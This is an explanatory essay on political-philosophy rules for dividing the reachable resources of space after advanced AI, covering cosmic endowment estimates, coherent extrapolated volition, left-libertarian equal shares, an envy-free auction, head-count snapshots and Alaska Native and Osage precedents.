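# Rules for dividing the resources of space among people and groups after advanced AI

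## What is to be divided and what a rule must settle

The division of space after advanced AI is a question in political philosophy and AI governance. If AI lets people send machines to other stars and galaxies, who should have a right to which part of them, and why? An answer is called an entitlement rule. Some proposed rules give every person an equal share, or fix the shares by a head count on one date. Others favour whoever reaches a star first, the people who built the AI, or the people who already own property. Still others rely on promises by AI companies to share their profits. Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work people can, or superintelligence, which would far surpass any human in nearly every field.

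Advanced AI matters to space settlement because it could automate the work. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and assumes that machines can eventually perform any task people can. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine with an AI on board, which lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers material and builds copies of itself. The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors made from Mercury, which takes about 31 years to dismantle in their model. After that, the most demanding of their launch plans needs six hours of the swarm's output. If the machine weighs 500 tonnes instead, the same plan takes about 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale. None of this technology exists yet, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that known physics allows it and that humanity could probably carry out such a project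 in the foreseeable future.

### How much there is

The usual name for the stock in question is the cosmic endowment: all the matter and energy that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe puts it out of reach. The stock is finite because the space between groups of galaxies keeps stretching, and the stretching speeds up. Suppose the scale factor *a*(*t*) stands for the size of space at time *t* relative to today. A light signal that leaves now can then cover, measured in today's distances and with the speed of light set to 1, at most

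$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)} \approx 16.6 \text{ billion light years,}$$

the value in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Since *a*(*t*) ends up growing exponentially, the integral converges, and no amount of waiting gets the signal any further.

Estimates of what lies inside that limit differ. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, gives about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives about 20 billion galaxies. Divided among some 8.2 billion living people, the first estimate is roughly 49 billion stars per person and the second is about 2.4 galaxies per person. These shares differ in size, since 49 billion stars is about a fifth of the Milky Way, which has around 250 billion stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's count.

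Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the speed of travel and the number of galaxies. Arbital shows no derivation, but Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.13 billion galaxies for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, that gives 4.13 × 10²⁰ stars, so Arbital's number probably rests on their count or a similar one. Ord takes the speed of light as the limit. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, lose speed as space expands, and get no farther than about 13.3 billion light years, which encloses roughly half of Ord's volume. Ord also uses a newer survey with a little over twice as many galaxies per unit of space. These two differences account for nearly all of the fivefold gap in galaxies. The number of stars per galaxy is also uncertain. Ord's own range runs from 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, and *A Map of the Universe* has about 2 × 10²¹ within reach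 of our radio signals.

| Estimate | Speed | Galaxies | Stars | Per living person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | not stated | not stated | 4 × 10²⁰ | 49 billion stars |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 50% of light | 116 million | not stated | 0.01 galaxies |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 99% of light | 4.13 billion | not stated | 0.5 galaxies |
| *A Map of the Universe* | light | not stated | 2 × 10²¹ | 240 billion stars |
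| Ord | light | 20 billion | 10²¹ to 10²³ | 2.4 galaxies |

A single share is enormous in any of these rows. Arbital estimates that the energy of one star, caught by solar panels, could run at least 10²⁵ lives of human complexity at once, though its stated inputs give 10²⁶. It calls the wider calculation "extreme handwaving", but even if the true figure were a billion times lower, one star would support more people than have ever lived.

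The limit on which galaxies can be reached is uncertain, because Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Present measurements fit that assumption but don't exclude the alternatives. Under some of them, the number of reachable galaxies has no finite limit, and under others, expansion eventually tears galaxies apart. If the assumption is wrong, a rule that assigns fractions of whatever is reachable would hold up better than one that assigns particular galaxies to particular holders.

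### One goal or many shares

It isn't obvious that anyone should divide the endowment at all. The main alternative is to settle on one goal for the whole of it. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The calculation includes every living human, but it isn't a majority vote. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer people into a specific future than to keep them out of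 one. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* treats CEV as far too difficult for a first advanced AI and recommends it for a second.

The case for dividing starts from the possibility that people's idealized values, meaning what they would want after learning more and reflecting longer under good conditions, still differ. Arbital considers it unlikely that all humans carry the same moral questions within them, and it says the AI should leave alone any matter on which extrapolated wishes conflict. Its example is pizza toppings, on which people needn't agree, but they could easily disagree about the best use of twenty billion galaxies too. One group might want the galaxies full of new people and another might want them left wild. If CEV produces no answer, someone still has to decide who may do what where, and dividing the galaxies is the natural way to do it. Division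 can therefore be the result of a merged process as well as an alternative to one.

Dividing resources also requires little sacrifice when there is so much to go round. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that people's non-moral preferences mostly concern their own lives rather than how matter is arranged across the universe, so many conflicts disappear once people can live in different ways. The commenter was defending CEV, but abundance makes it easier both to accept a common plan and to provide enough resources for separate ones.

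Separate plans do badly at satisfying moral preferences about other people's conduct. Someone who wants no animal to suffer anywhere gains little from owning 2.4 galaxies in which none does. According to Arbital, a small minority with strong feelings on this would probably prevail under CEV, because hardly anyone else would gain much from cruelty. Under a plain division, that minority has no say over its neighbours. A note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how bad this could get in bargaining where each party's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator, and the same arithmetic applies to division. If 1% of people would use their resources to create something 100 times as bad as the others' use is good, equal shares with no limits on use give a total of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. Anyone who favours division therefore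 has to say what holders may not do with their shares.

### The choices every rule makes

A rule must first specify who can hold the resources. The holders might be individuals, states, or communities that share a way of life, and the rule must also specify whether they can include AIs or people not yet born.

It then needs a unit. "Equal shares" means little until someone says equal in what, and the obvious units come apart:

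- *Mass.* By Ord's account 98% of all matter is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be impossible to use. Equal masses could be very unequal in value.
- *Usable energy.* Stars will give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. The worth of a given star thus depends on which technology its holder has.
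- *Distance.* Travellers limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter open to travellers at light speed, because volume grows with the cube of distance.
- *Time of access.* Even at light speed, half of the reachable galaxies take up to 30 billion years to reach, and the last tenth take longer than 60 billion. Some holders wouldn't mind. In theory a patient owner could do far more computing with the same energy in a colder universe, though Ord treats that as an upper bound. An owner who wants somewhere to live soon would prefer one nearby star.

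Distance also determines whether a holder can stay in touch with a share. *A causal limit to communication* treats the maximum distance light can travel as a budget for the trip out and the signal home. A probe moving at a fraction *v* of light speed uses *R*/*v* of the budget to reach distance *R*, and its signal home uses another *R*. Probes can reach *v* times the maximum distance, but can signal home only from within *v*/(1 + *v*) times the maximum. The fraction of settled space that can ever signal home is therefore 1/(1 + *v*)³, which is half at 26% of light speed and about one eighth close to light speed.

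This matters for the third choice, the kind of right that a share confers. Full ownership would let the holder use the share, keep others out and pass it on. A right of use is narrower, and might not allow the holder to destroy or sell the share. A right to income gives the holder part of what others produce there, and a vote gives a say in how everyone's resources are run. In most of a quickly settled region, the last two would be useless to anyone who stays on Earth. No income could come back from those galaxies, and the holder could never find out whether the settlers had kept to the terms, so any conditions a rule attaches to the far galaxies must be sent out with the probes.

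Finally, a rule must settle when the division takes place. Waiting loses only a small share of the total. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one part in five billion, and Ord finds that a delay of 50 million years would lose only 1%. So there is ample time for reflection, provided nobody launches in the meantime. *Space governance*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that a brief burst of early launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and fix their values and forms of government for an extremely long time. It also gives a reason to seek agreement early. States care less about the very distant future than humanity as a whole should, which could make them unusually willing to be generous about it now, although 80,000 Hours concedes that this may not hold in practice. It may be best to agree early on who has a claim and on a ban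 on unilateral launches, and to assign particular galaxies much later.

### Four tests

Many rules can answer all four of those questions and still be bad ones. Four tests help to sort them.

One test of a rule is whether people would accept it without knowing their own position under it, which John Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be either the founder of an AI company or a farmer in a country with no data centres has no reason to favour either. The test works well for identifying rules that merely suit the people who wrote them, but less well for deciding how much inequality to allow, because people who fear a poor outcome will choose differently from people who are willing to gamble.

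The second test is how a rule affects conduct before the division. If the first to build superintelligence takes the most, developers have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. If shares depend on population at some later date, groups have a reason to multiply, and minds that run on computers could do so very fast. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, strongly advises against any proposal that would encourage racing, and offers the CEV of all humankind as one that would not. This test matters more because humanity as a whole gains almost nothing from reaching the galaxies a decade sooner, so a rule that rewards speed puts everyone in more danger only to shift resources to the winner.

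Another test is whether the rule leaves out anyone with a good claim. The clearest example is a child born the day after a head count. Animals and AIs with interests of their own are harder cases. CEV has the same problem, because it extrapolates from humans who exist now and protects everyone else only as far as those humans would wish. This problem also limits the first test, since whoever sets up the veil has already decided who is behind it.

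The last test is whether the people in control would carry the rule out. In Arbital's discussion of CEV, Alice, Bob and Carol try to agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should later do with an AI that doesn't yet exist, and to set up commitments or checks that will hold them to it. Agreement is easier while nobody knows what the AI's answer will be, because Alice can give the others little reason to prefer her wishes to Bob's. That advantage shrinks as it becomes clear who will control the AI. A rule that everyone would have accepted while the outcome was unknown may then need the consent of a few people who know they would do better without it.

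## Equal shares for every living person

The simplest entitlement rule gives an equal share to everyone alive at the time of the division. The main argument for it is that nobody made the stars. A farmer can claim a field because she cleared it, and a company can claim software because it wrote it, but nobody has done anything to a galaxy four billion light years away that would give them a better claim to it than anyone else. Equal shares then look like the default, and anyone who wants more should have to give the others a reason. People born later, copies of people and AI systems may also have claims, but the argument is easiest to follow for people alive now.

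### From unmade things to equal claims

Left-libertarians have developed this argument furthest. They hold that each person owns their body and labour, and that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense. Right-libertarians accept the first claim but reject the second.

Hillel Steiner (2009) argues in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* that everything people make comes from natural resources and labour, so a title to a made thing is only as good as the titles to the resources that went into it. People own their labour, but nobody's labour made the natural resources, so whoever takes some must meet John Locke's condition and leave "enough, and as good" for others. Once people have taken everything, they can't leave any for others, so Steiner thinks holders must instead pay the value of their natural resources into a global fund, and everyone in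 the world has a right to an equal portion of it. Under this rule, a settler who built a city around a star would keep the city and pay the fund only the value of the star.

In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Michael Otsuka (2006) argues that a person may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous when they let each person reach the same level of welfare, so someone who needs more resources to live equally well gets more. Otsuka argues against Robert Nozick, the best-known right-libertarian, who lets a person take land as long as nobody ends up worse off than they would be if no one owned land privately. Otsuka objects that the first taker could then keep nearly all the gains. The problem would be extreme in space, where one company could take every reachable galaxy without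 making anyone on Earth poorer than they are today.

Mathias Risse, in *The Human Right to Water and Common Ownership of the Earth*, starts from nearly the same position but concludes that each person is entitled to much less. In *EIA Interview* (Risse and Tessitore 2010), he subtracts from the earth everything that people have added to it. Everyone needs what remains and nobody has a special entitlement to it, so any two people have symmetrical claims. He avoids the word "equality" because symmetry can take several forms. Each person might own an equal part, each might have a veto over every use, or each might be free to use the whole but not to exclude others. Risse prefers the last of these, which he calls common ownership. His model is the old town common, where residents could graze a limited number of cattle but couldn't demand a fenced plot of their own. Co-owners have a right to the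 opportunity to meet their basic needs from the common stock.

| | What everyone has equally | What someone who takes a galaxy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Steiner | a portion of the value of natural resources | pay the galaxy's value into a shared fund |
| Otsuka | the opportunity for welfare | leave others enough to do equally well |
| Risse | the opportunity to meet basic needs | avoid stopping anyone from meeting them |

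Risse's version would guarantee people very little of space, because nobody needs a galaxy to meet basic needs. In *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?*, his paper on climate change, Risse (2008) similarly denies that collective ownership supports equal rights per person to the atmosphere, which nobody made either. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), a critical essay on his theory, explains that if no property rules exist, I may fence off more land than I need, and you may take the excess from me. Without such rules in space, people could claim galaxies and take them from one another in the same way.

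In Risse's view, the number of people in a region should also be proportionate to its usefulness, which would restrain the scramble. If the population of the United States fell to two people, he thinks it would be seriously wrong for them to use surveillance technology to keep everyone else out. By the same reasoning, ten people shouldn't be allowed to keep everyone else out of a billion galaxies. This principle brings common ownership closer to equal shares, but Risse developed it for immigration on Earth, and he admits that nobody has yet worked out how to measure the usefulness of different regions.

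The main question is what follows from the fact that nobody has a special claim to a resource. Perhaps nobody has any claim until someone takes it, which would also treat everyone the same. A contribution to *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) rejects any basic natural right to equal amounts of raw material. Steiner answers that taking something means keeping others out by force. Before you fenced off a galaxy, I was as free to use it as you were, so if you take more than an equal share, you owe me for the freedom I lost. I think you owe this because I must now stay away, not merely because you own something.

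The economist Murray Rothbard ridiculed collective ownership by asking whether a newborn baby in Pakistan could really have a claim to a plot in Iowa that Smith has just turned into a field. Risse answers that the baby can have a claim equal to Smith's without having a right to evict him. This reply works better for stars than for farmland, because an untouched galaxy has no occupant to evict and no one's work to subtract from the value being shared.

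The argument might also require sharing inherited wealth equally, though, because nobody alive made most of that wealth either, including the science behind AI. *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration* discusses this objection and excludes inherited wealth from the common pool. One reason to exclude it is that inherited things, unlike stars, had makers who could choose whom to give them to.

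### Equal tokens, unequal lots

Equal shares needn't be identical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin showed why in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) with an imaginary auction. Shipwrecked people reach an uninhabited island and agree that none of them has a prior right to anything there. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid with. An auctioneer proposes a price for every lot and adjusts the prices until buyers want exactly what is for sale. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

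Suppose three people bid for a nearby star system and two distant galaxies. Each has 100 tokens, which are worthless after the auction, and anyone can buy part of a lot. Ruth wants somewhere to live soon. Omar wants to found a civilization that can send news home, which galaxy A is close enough to allow and galaxy B isn't. Lena wants as many stars as possible but worries about what could go wrong on the longer journey. Each spreads 100 points over the lots to show how much they matter to them:

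| Lot | Stars | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near star system | 1 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Galaxy A, 4 billion light years away | 60 billion | 30 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Galaxy B, 12 billion light years away | 200 billion | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The auctioneer opens at 100 tokens per lot. Ruth bids for the star system, Omar and Lena both bid for galaxy A, and nobody bids for galaxy B. The auctioneer then raises the price of A to 120 tokens and lowers the price of B to 80. At these prices, Lena gets half a point per token from either galaxy. She buys all of B for 80 tokens and a sixth of A with her last 20. Omar spends his 100 tokens on the other five sixths of A, and Ruth buys the star system.

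Ruth now has one star, Omar has 50 billion and Lena has 210 billion, yet none of them prefers another's bundle to their own. Ruth values her own bundle at 60 points, Omar's at 25 and Lena's at 15. Omar values his own at 50, Lena's at 30 and Ruth's at 20. Lena values her own and Omar's at 50 each, and Ruth's at zero.

This works because everyone has the same budget. If *p* is the list of prices and *x*ᵢ is the bundle that person *i* likes best among those costing at most 100 tokens, then for any other person *j*,

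$$p \cdot x_j \le 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(x_j),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the value that *i* puts on a bundle. Person *i* could have afforded *j*'s bundle and chose something else.

If each bidder took a third of every lot, the division would also pass the envy test, but each person's share would be worth only 33 points to them, compared with 60, 50 and 50 after the auction. All three therefore prefer the auction's result to identical shares. The points don't measure one person's happiness against another's, so Ruth's 60 doesn't mean that she did better than Omar.

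The auction also gives Steiner's fund a way to set prices. The three lots are worth 300 tokens in total, so each person's equal share is 100. If Lena took both galaxies, she would owe the fund 200 and get 100 back. Prices from ordinary markets would be harder to defend. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* discusses the objection that the market value of natural resources reflects how people produce and consume them. Today, market value also reflects how much money each buyer has. Equal tokens remove that influence, although bidders would still need good information about lots that nobody has visited.

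### A starting point with less to fight over

Yudkowsky's case for equality depends less on ownership. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts by giving equal weight to every living person's idealized wishes. This gives people an equal say in a common plan but doesn't determine what each person ends up owning.

Arbital gives several reasons for counting everyone alive equally. Developers who extrapolated only their own wishes, or their friends', would be acting like jerks towards everyone else and would give the people they left out a motive to oppose the project or seize it. If the developers may add weight for one group, every other group has a reason to demand the same. Counting everyone alive equally is a simple Schelling point, the game theory term for an option people can settle on because it stands out. It also reduces the temptation for programmers to give themselves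 more weight.

Equal shares would give AI developers less reason to race, because a developer who finished a month ahead of a rival would still get one of 8.2 billion shares.

But peace can't be the whole reason for equality. Arbital leaves out the dead partly because they won't protest, and lets the living include them later if they wish. Yet it counts small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't protest either. It gives practical reasons for this, such as that relatives might take offence and that exceptions would complicate the boundary of who counts. It also argues that ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting future seems less decent than ignoring the dead.

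A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that equality stands out from other formulas. A rich person might propose weights based on present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. If the purpose is to avoid conflict, the commenter argues, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weights would drastically cut the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator. This is a good objection to the argument from peace, because equality gives people less to argue about when they choose a formula but doesn't give the powerful a reason to accept it. Its defenders still need the argument that nobody has a better claim.

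### Unequal needs

People with equal tokens can still end up unequally well off. If Omar has an illness that takes half his resources to manage, he is worse off than Lena even if he wouldn't trade his lots for hers. Otsuka calls the envy test a weaker form of equality for this reason. His own principle compensates people who are less able to turn resources into welfare. He illustrates it with an island where disabled people own the beachfront and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers want to use the beach, so they trade food for access without anyone having to force them to help.

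Mises Review objects that Otsuka's scheme leaves self-ownership almost worthless to the able-bodied. Otsuka replies that the able-bodied must have large enough holdings that they never have to work for others to survive. That condition is easy to meet when there are galaxies to divide, though it would be hard on a crowded island. A more serious difficulty is how much someone would have to know before taking a resource. *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a blog post on Otsuka's book of that name, notes that Nozick's test requires far less knowledge. Under Otsuka's test, the taker would have to know what share would let each of 8.2 billion people do equally well. People who always want more could also end up with most of the universe, unless someone could distinguish a disability from an ambition.

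Dworkin's answer is to have people decide how much insurance to buy before the auction, without knowing their own risks. Suppose the average person would give up 10 of 100 tokens to insure against a condition that affects one person in ten. Everyone then pays 10, and each person with the condition receives 100, which leaves them with 190 tokens to bid with. This avoids having to measure welfare, but someone must still estimate how much insurance people would have bought.

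*Natural Resources* goes further and rejects equal shares as the general aim. It gives first priority to people's access to the resources they need for their basic rights. It then proposes spending the proceeds of any global resource tax on reducing inequalities of all kinds, so people who are poor in other ways would get more. Defenders of equal shares can accept much of this by setting aside a reserve before the auction. A reserve of one extra star for every living person would use a negligible part of the stock. It would have to be nearby to help anyone soon, but even if it came entirely from the Milky Way, it would use only about 3% of the galaxy's stars.

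### Effort and past injustice

Another objection is that equal shares seem to ignore what people have done. Part of the reply is that they equalize only the start. Otsuka borrows an example from Dworkin in which Adrian and Bruce have the same talents and initial holdings. Adrian works and invests while Bruce relaxes on the beach and spends his share. A year later Adrian is much richer, and Otsuka thinks it would be unfair to equalize their wealth, because Bruce would then have had both the leisure and the money. Similarly, someone who turned their galaxy into a thriving civilization would owe nothing to a neighbour who left theirs idle.

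Effort before the division is different, because some people will have worked hard on the AI that makes the stars reachable. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, allow that talented people might claim more of what they help to produce, but find it much less plausible that talent earns a larger share of unowned resources. An engineer could therefore deserve a high price for a probe without deserving the galaxy it reaches. Risse (2004), in *Does left-libertarianism have coherent foundations?*, suspects that the reasons for letting people own their labour conflict with the reasons for sharing resources equally. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka answer that people and stars have different moral status, so different principles can govern them. This makes the two principles consistent, but it doesn't show that someone who accepts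 one must accept the other.

Past injustice is harder for equal shares to address. If one family stole another's land a century ago, giving both the same number of stars does not undo the theft. Left-libertarians can reply that the victims have a claim against whoever now holds the gains from the theft, which do not include the stars. Steiner's fund already works this way on Earth, because people who hold more than an equal portion of natural resources owe the excess. But some wrongs have no traceable proceeds, and some of the people responsible have died or have nothing left to pay with. It may be best to settle such claims from a reserve and divide the remainder equally. A tribunal would then have to decide which claims count, and equal shares would lose some of their appealing simplicity.

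### Waste and cruelty

Many people might squander an equal share, a risk Steiner accepts. In an earlier paper, *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (1987), he treats a single payment at adulthood as one way to deliver each person's share of resource value. He now calls a capital grant the less paternalistic option because, unlike a regular income, it lets people follow their own attitudes to time and risk. A regular income isn't possible for the far galaxies anyway, and waste in one galaxy takes nothing from the owner of another. An observer who cares about the total good in the universe may still regret the loss, but preventing it would require someone to judge which uses are good enough, and people would fight over who that should be.

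Cruelty is a stronger objection because it has victims. If Lena fills her galaxies with suffering minds, people can object without envying her, so the envy test can't detect the problem. Arbital considers an extreme case in which 90% of people, even after reflection, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. Under its proposed safeguard, the AI first works out everyone's CEV with equal weights. It then uses the idealized wishes of the people who contributed to the project to accept or reject that result, but not to edit it. If the result is rejected, the AI recalculates without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to override others unilaterally if they had the power. It then repeats the contributors' check once, and shuts down if the new result is also rejected.

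The safeguard protects possible victims, but it gives contributors a veto that nobody else has. A division into shares can avoid that by putting the same limits on every holder, such as a ban on torture and slavery, without changing the size of the shares. Ruth, Omar and Lena would bid for lots under the same ban, and the prices would reflect it. They would still need to agree on what counts as torture when the victims may be minds unlike any that exist today.

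## Counting people once or counting them again

An equal division needs a list of the people who get a share, and that list keeps changing. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die. A rule can handle this with either a snapshot or a running head count. A snapshot counts people on one date and fixes who holds shares from then on. A running head count repeats the division over time and includes everyone alive at each round, which sounds fairer. But it also lets a group enlarge its share by creating more people, and advanced AI could make that very easy.

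### What a copy is worth

Suppose *N* people hold equal shares, and one of them, Ada, makes *k* copies of her own mind that run on computers. If the next count treats every copy as a person, there are *N* + *k* claimants, and Ada and her copies together hold

$$\frac{k+1}{N+k}$$

of the total. Every further copy raises this fraction. With 8.2 billion people and a trillion copies, it comes to about 99.2%. Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies would then go as follows:

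| Copies Ada makes | Combined share of Ada and her copies | Galaxies left for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 8.2 billion | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 11% | 2.2 |
| 8.2 billion | 50% | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 99.2% | 0.02 |

If the copies also copy themselves, they get just over half of everything after 33 doublings and more than 99% after 40. There would also be enough energy to run them. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Shulman discuss how many minds sunlight could run if computers became as efficient as brains, which use about 20 watts. At that efficiency, a trillion copies would need roughly twice the power humanity uses now. Shulman estimates that the solar system could support 50 trillion such minds for every living person, so Ada could run all her copies on 2% of an equal share of its energy. Nobody yet knows how to copy a human mind, but AI systems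 are software and can already be copied.

Other people could respond by copying themselves too. If all 8.2 billion people made a trillion copies each, every original person's group would again have one part in 8.2 billion, but each mind would have only about a quarter of a star. Nobody could safely stop first, because a group that stopped while the others continued would lose nearly all of its share.

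Ordinary families would cause the same problem more slowly. If two groups start at equal size and one grows by 2% a year while the other doesn't grow, the growing group has 88% of the people after a century and 98% after two. Two centuries is a very short time compared with the billions of years it takes to reach most galaxies.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the same problem for a basic income paid from taxes. If digital minds multiply quickly and have the same right to the payment as humans, an equal payment must fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Equal votes would also give digital minds, as the majority, control of the tax and property laws. So if galaxies were divided by a running head count, humans couldn't rely on a democratic vote to correct the rule later.

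### The case for counting once

Under a snapshot, Ada still has one share after she copies herself. She can divide it among her copies, but she can't get any of her neighbours' shares by making them. James Bennett, in a talk on space property summarized by the Foresight Institute, says that a first dividend from natural resources would need an instantaneous head count, because otherwise people would have children or migrate to collect more.

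A snapshot also suits resources that nobody can take back once they are allocated. A state can reduce next year's payments, but it can't recall settlers from a galaxy 12 billion light years away. Once the probes have left, a running count could redistribute only income that still reaches the centre and galaxies that nobody has yet received. Holders can also plan better under a snapshot, because their shares don't shrink when the rest of the population grows.

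Counting people only once disadvantages those born later. Since nobody made the stars, a child born the day after the count has as good a claim to them as a child born the day before. Yet the older child gets 2.4 galaxies, while the younger gets only what her relatives choose to give her. Inheritance then makes the shares unequal quite fast. A share can pass down whole in a family with one child per generation, but in a family where everyone has four children, each great-grandchild gets a sixty-fourth of it, ignoring what spouses bring in. It may be fair for parents to have less because they chose to have a large family, but this rule leaves their children with less instead.

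A defender of the snapshot could say that people who don't exist yet have no claims. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a strict version of this view, on which morality concerns only people who already exist, and point out that it would leave no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. Most people would reject that. The defence also stops working once a child is born after the snapshot, because she then exists and still has no share.

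### Alaska Natives born after 1971

The United States took a snapshot of this kind in Alaska. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 ended Alaska Natives' ancestral land claims in return for about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion. The land and money went to new corporations that Native people would own. According to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, people could enrol if they were alive on 18 December 1971, the day the Act became law, and had at least a quarter Native ancestry. Each received up to 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many received up to 100 more in a village corporation. The regional corporations began with 78,717 shareholders.

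Anyone born after the cut-off had to wait to inherit stock or receive it as a gift. Under the Act as amended (U.S. Congress, *P.L. 92–203*, 1971), a dead shareholder's stock passes by will or under the ordinary law of inheritance. Nelson Angapak, chairman of the Calista regional corporation, expected about 40,000 Natives to have been born after the cut-off by 1991 (Multinational Monitor, 1986). That was about half the number of original shareholders.

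U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-241* (1988) offered a remedy, but it let each corporation's existing shareholders decide whether to admit people born after the cut-off. Voting to admit them would go against the shareholders' own financial interest, because the same profits would be divided among more shares. When Calista's shareholders voted to open enrolment, the company estimated that its number of shareholders could grow from 13,000 to at least 38,000, according to Alaska Public Media's *In historic vote, Calista shareholders choose to enroll afterborns* (2015).

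Whether the corporations enrolled people born later made a large difference to who owned them. According to GAO, Arctic Slope, which did, grew from 3,738 shareholders to 11,090 by 2012, while Bering Straits, which hadn't yet, grew only from 6,333 to 6,455. Inheritance spread some of the original stock among more people, but in smaller and smaller holdings. Most Bristol Bay shareholders held 60 to 70 shares in the 1980s and 1990s, and the average is now about 45, according to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*.

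Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes how this rule affected Justin Mitchak Gatten, a 37-year-old in Utqiagvik. The local village corporation owned land there, much of it unoccupied, and offered homesites to its original shareholders. Gatten had inherited ten shares from his mother but didn't qualify. He was renting an old quonset hut outside town with his wife and four children.

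The same report shows how people's views can change once they hold shares. Gerad Godfrey, born in 1972, watched three older siblings collect thousands of dollars in dividends. He resented it so much that he refused his father's request for help with a campaign for a board seat. He later inherited shares from his grandmother and now opposes issuing new ones to descendants, largely because they would dilute the existing stock. His corporation, Afognak, pays about $20,000 a year on 100 shares. Godfrey also argues that the original shareholders gave up early payouts to build the business. That is a serious argument about a company, or about a galaxy that someone has spent a thousand years developing, but it doesn't apply to galaxies that nobody has touched.

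Three more regional corporations opened their rolls in October 2025, almost 54 years after the cut-off. By White's count, nine of the twelve now offer stock to descendants. Bristol Bay had been polling its shareholders on the question every couple of years since about the 1990s, its chief executive told KDLG (2025), a local public radio station. Descendants get 20 shares at Bristol Bay, according to the Bristol Bay Native Corporation, and 50 at Bering Straits, according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). Chugach Alaska Corporation's *Opening the Rolls* limits enrolment to the children of original shareholders, apart from people who missed the first count, so grandchildren face a new cut-off.

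These shareholders were voting on whether to admit their own children and grandchildren, and many corporations still took decades. People who own galaxies would have even less reason to dilute their holdings for strangers. So before anyone receives a share, a snapshot rule should specify what people born later will get.

### The Osage roll and the Alaska dividend

The Osage Nation in Oklahoma shows that inheritance can also be dangerous. Under the Osage Allotment Act of 1906, officials drew up a roll of 2,229 people. The tribe kept its oil and other minerals in common, and each person on the roll received an equal share of the income, called a headright. Children born after the roll closed in July 1907 could get a headright, or part of one, only by inheriting it.

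Oil then made the headrights very valuable. In 1923 the Osage received about $30 million, or some $13,000 per headright. Federal law treated many Osage as unable to manage their money and assigned them white guardians, some of whom stole from them. Outsiders could also inherit headrights, which gave them a reason to marry Osage people and kill them. William Hale, a local rancher, arranged the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually to his family. At least two dozen Osage died in the killings of the 1920s. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage from inheriting headrights from people of half or more Osage ancestry.

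The murders had many causes, including racism and corrupt local officials, but the form of the share mattered too, because an heir could gain a whole headright from one death. If the living members had instead divided the income afresh each year, a death would have raised each survivor's payment by about $6. Some of the new Alaska Native stock avoids the problem in another way. White reports that descendants' shares usually last for the holder's lifetime and then return to the corporation, so relatives don't inherit them.

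Alaska also has the best-known scheme that counts people again each year. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal dividend from the fund's earnings nearly every autumn. Adults generally qualify after a full calendar year in the state, and babies qualify for the year of their birth if a parent does. A child born in Alaska in January 1972, too late for the Native settlement, could therefore still collect the first dividend at the age of ten. The payment was $1,000 in 1982, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 again in 2025. An earlier plan would have paid people more for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

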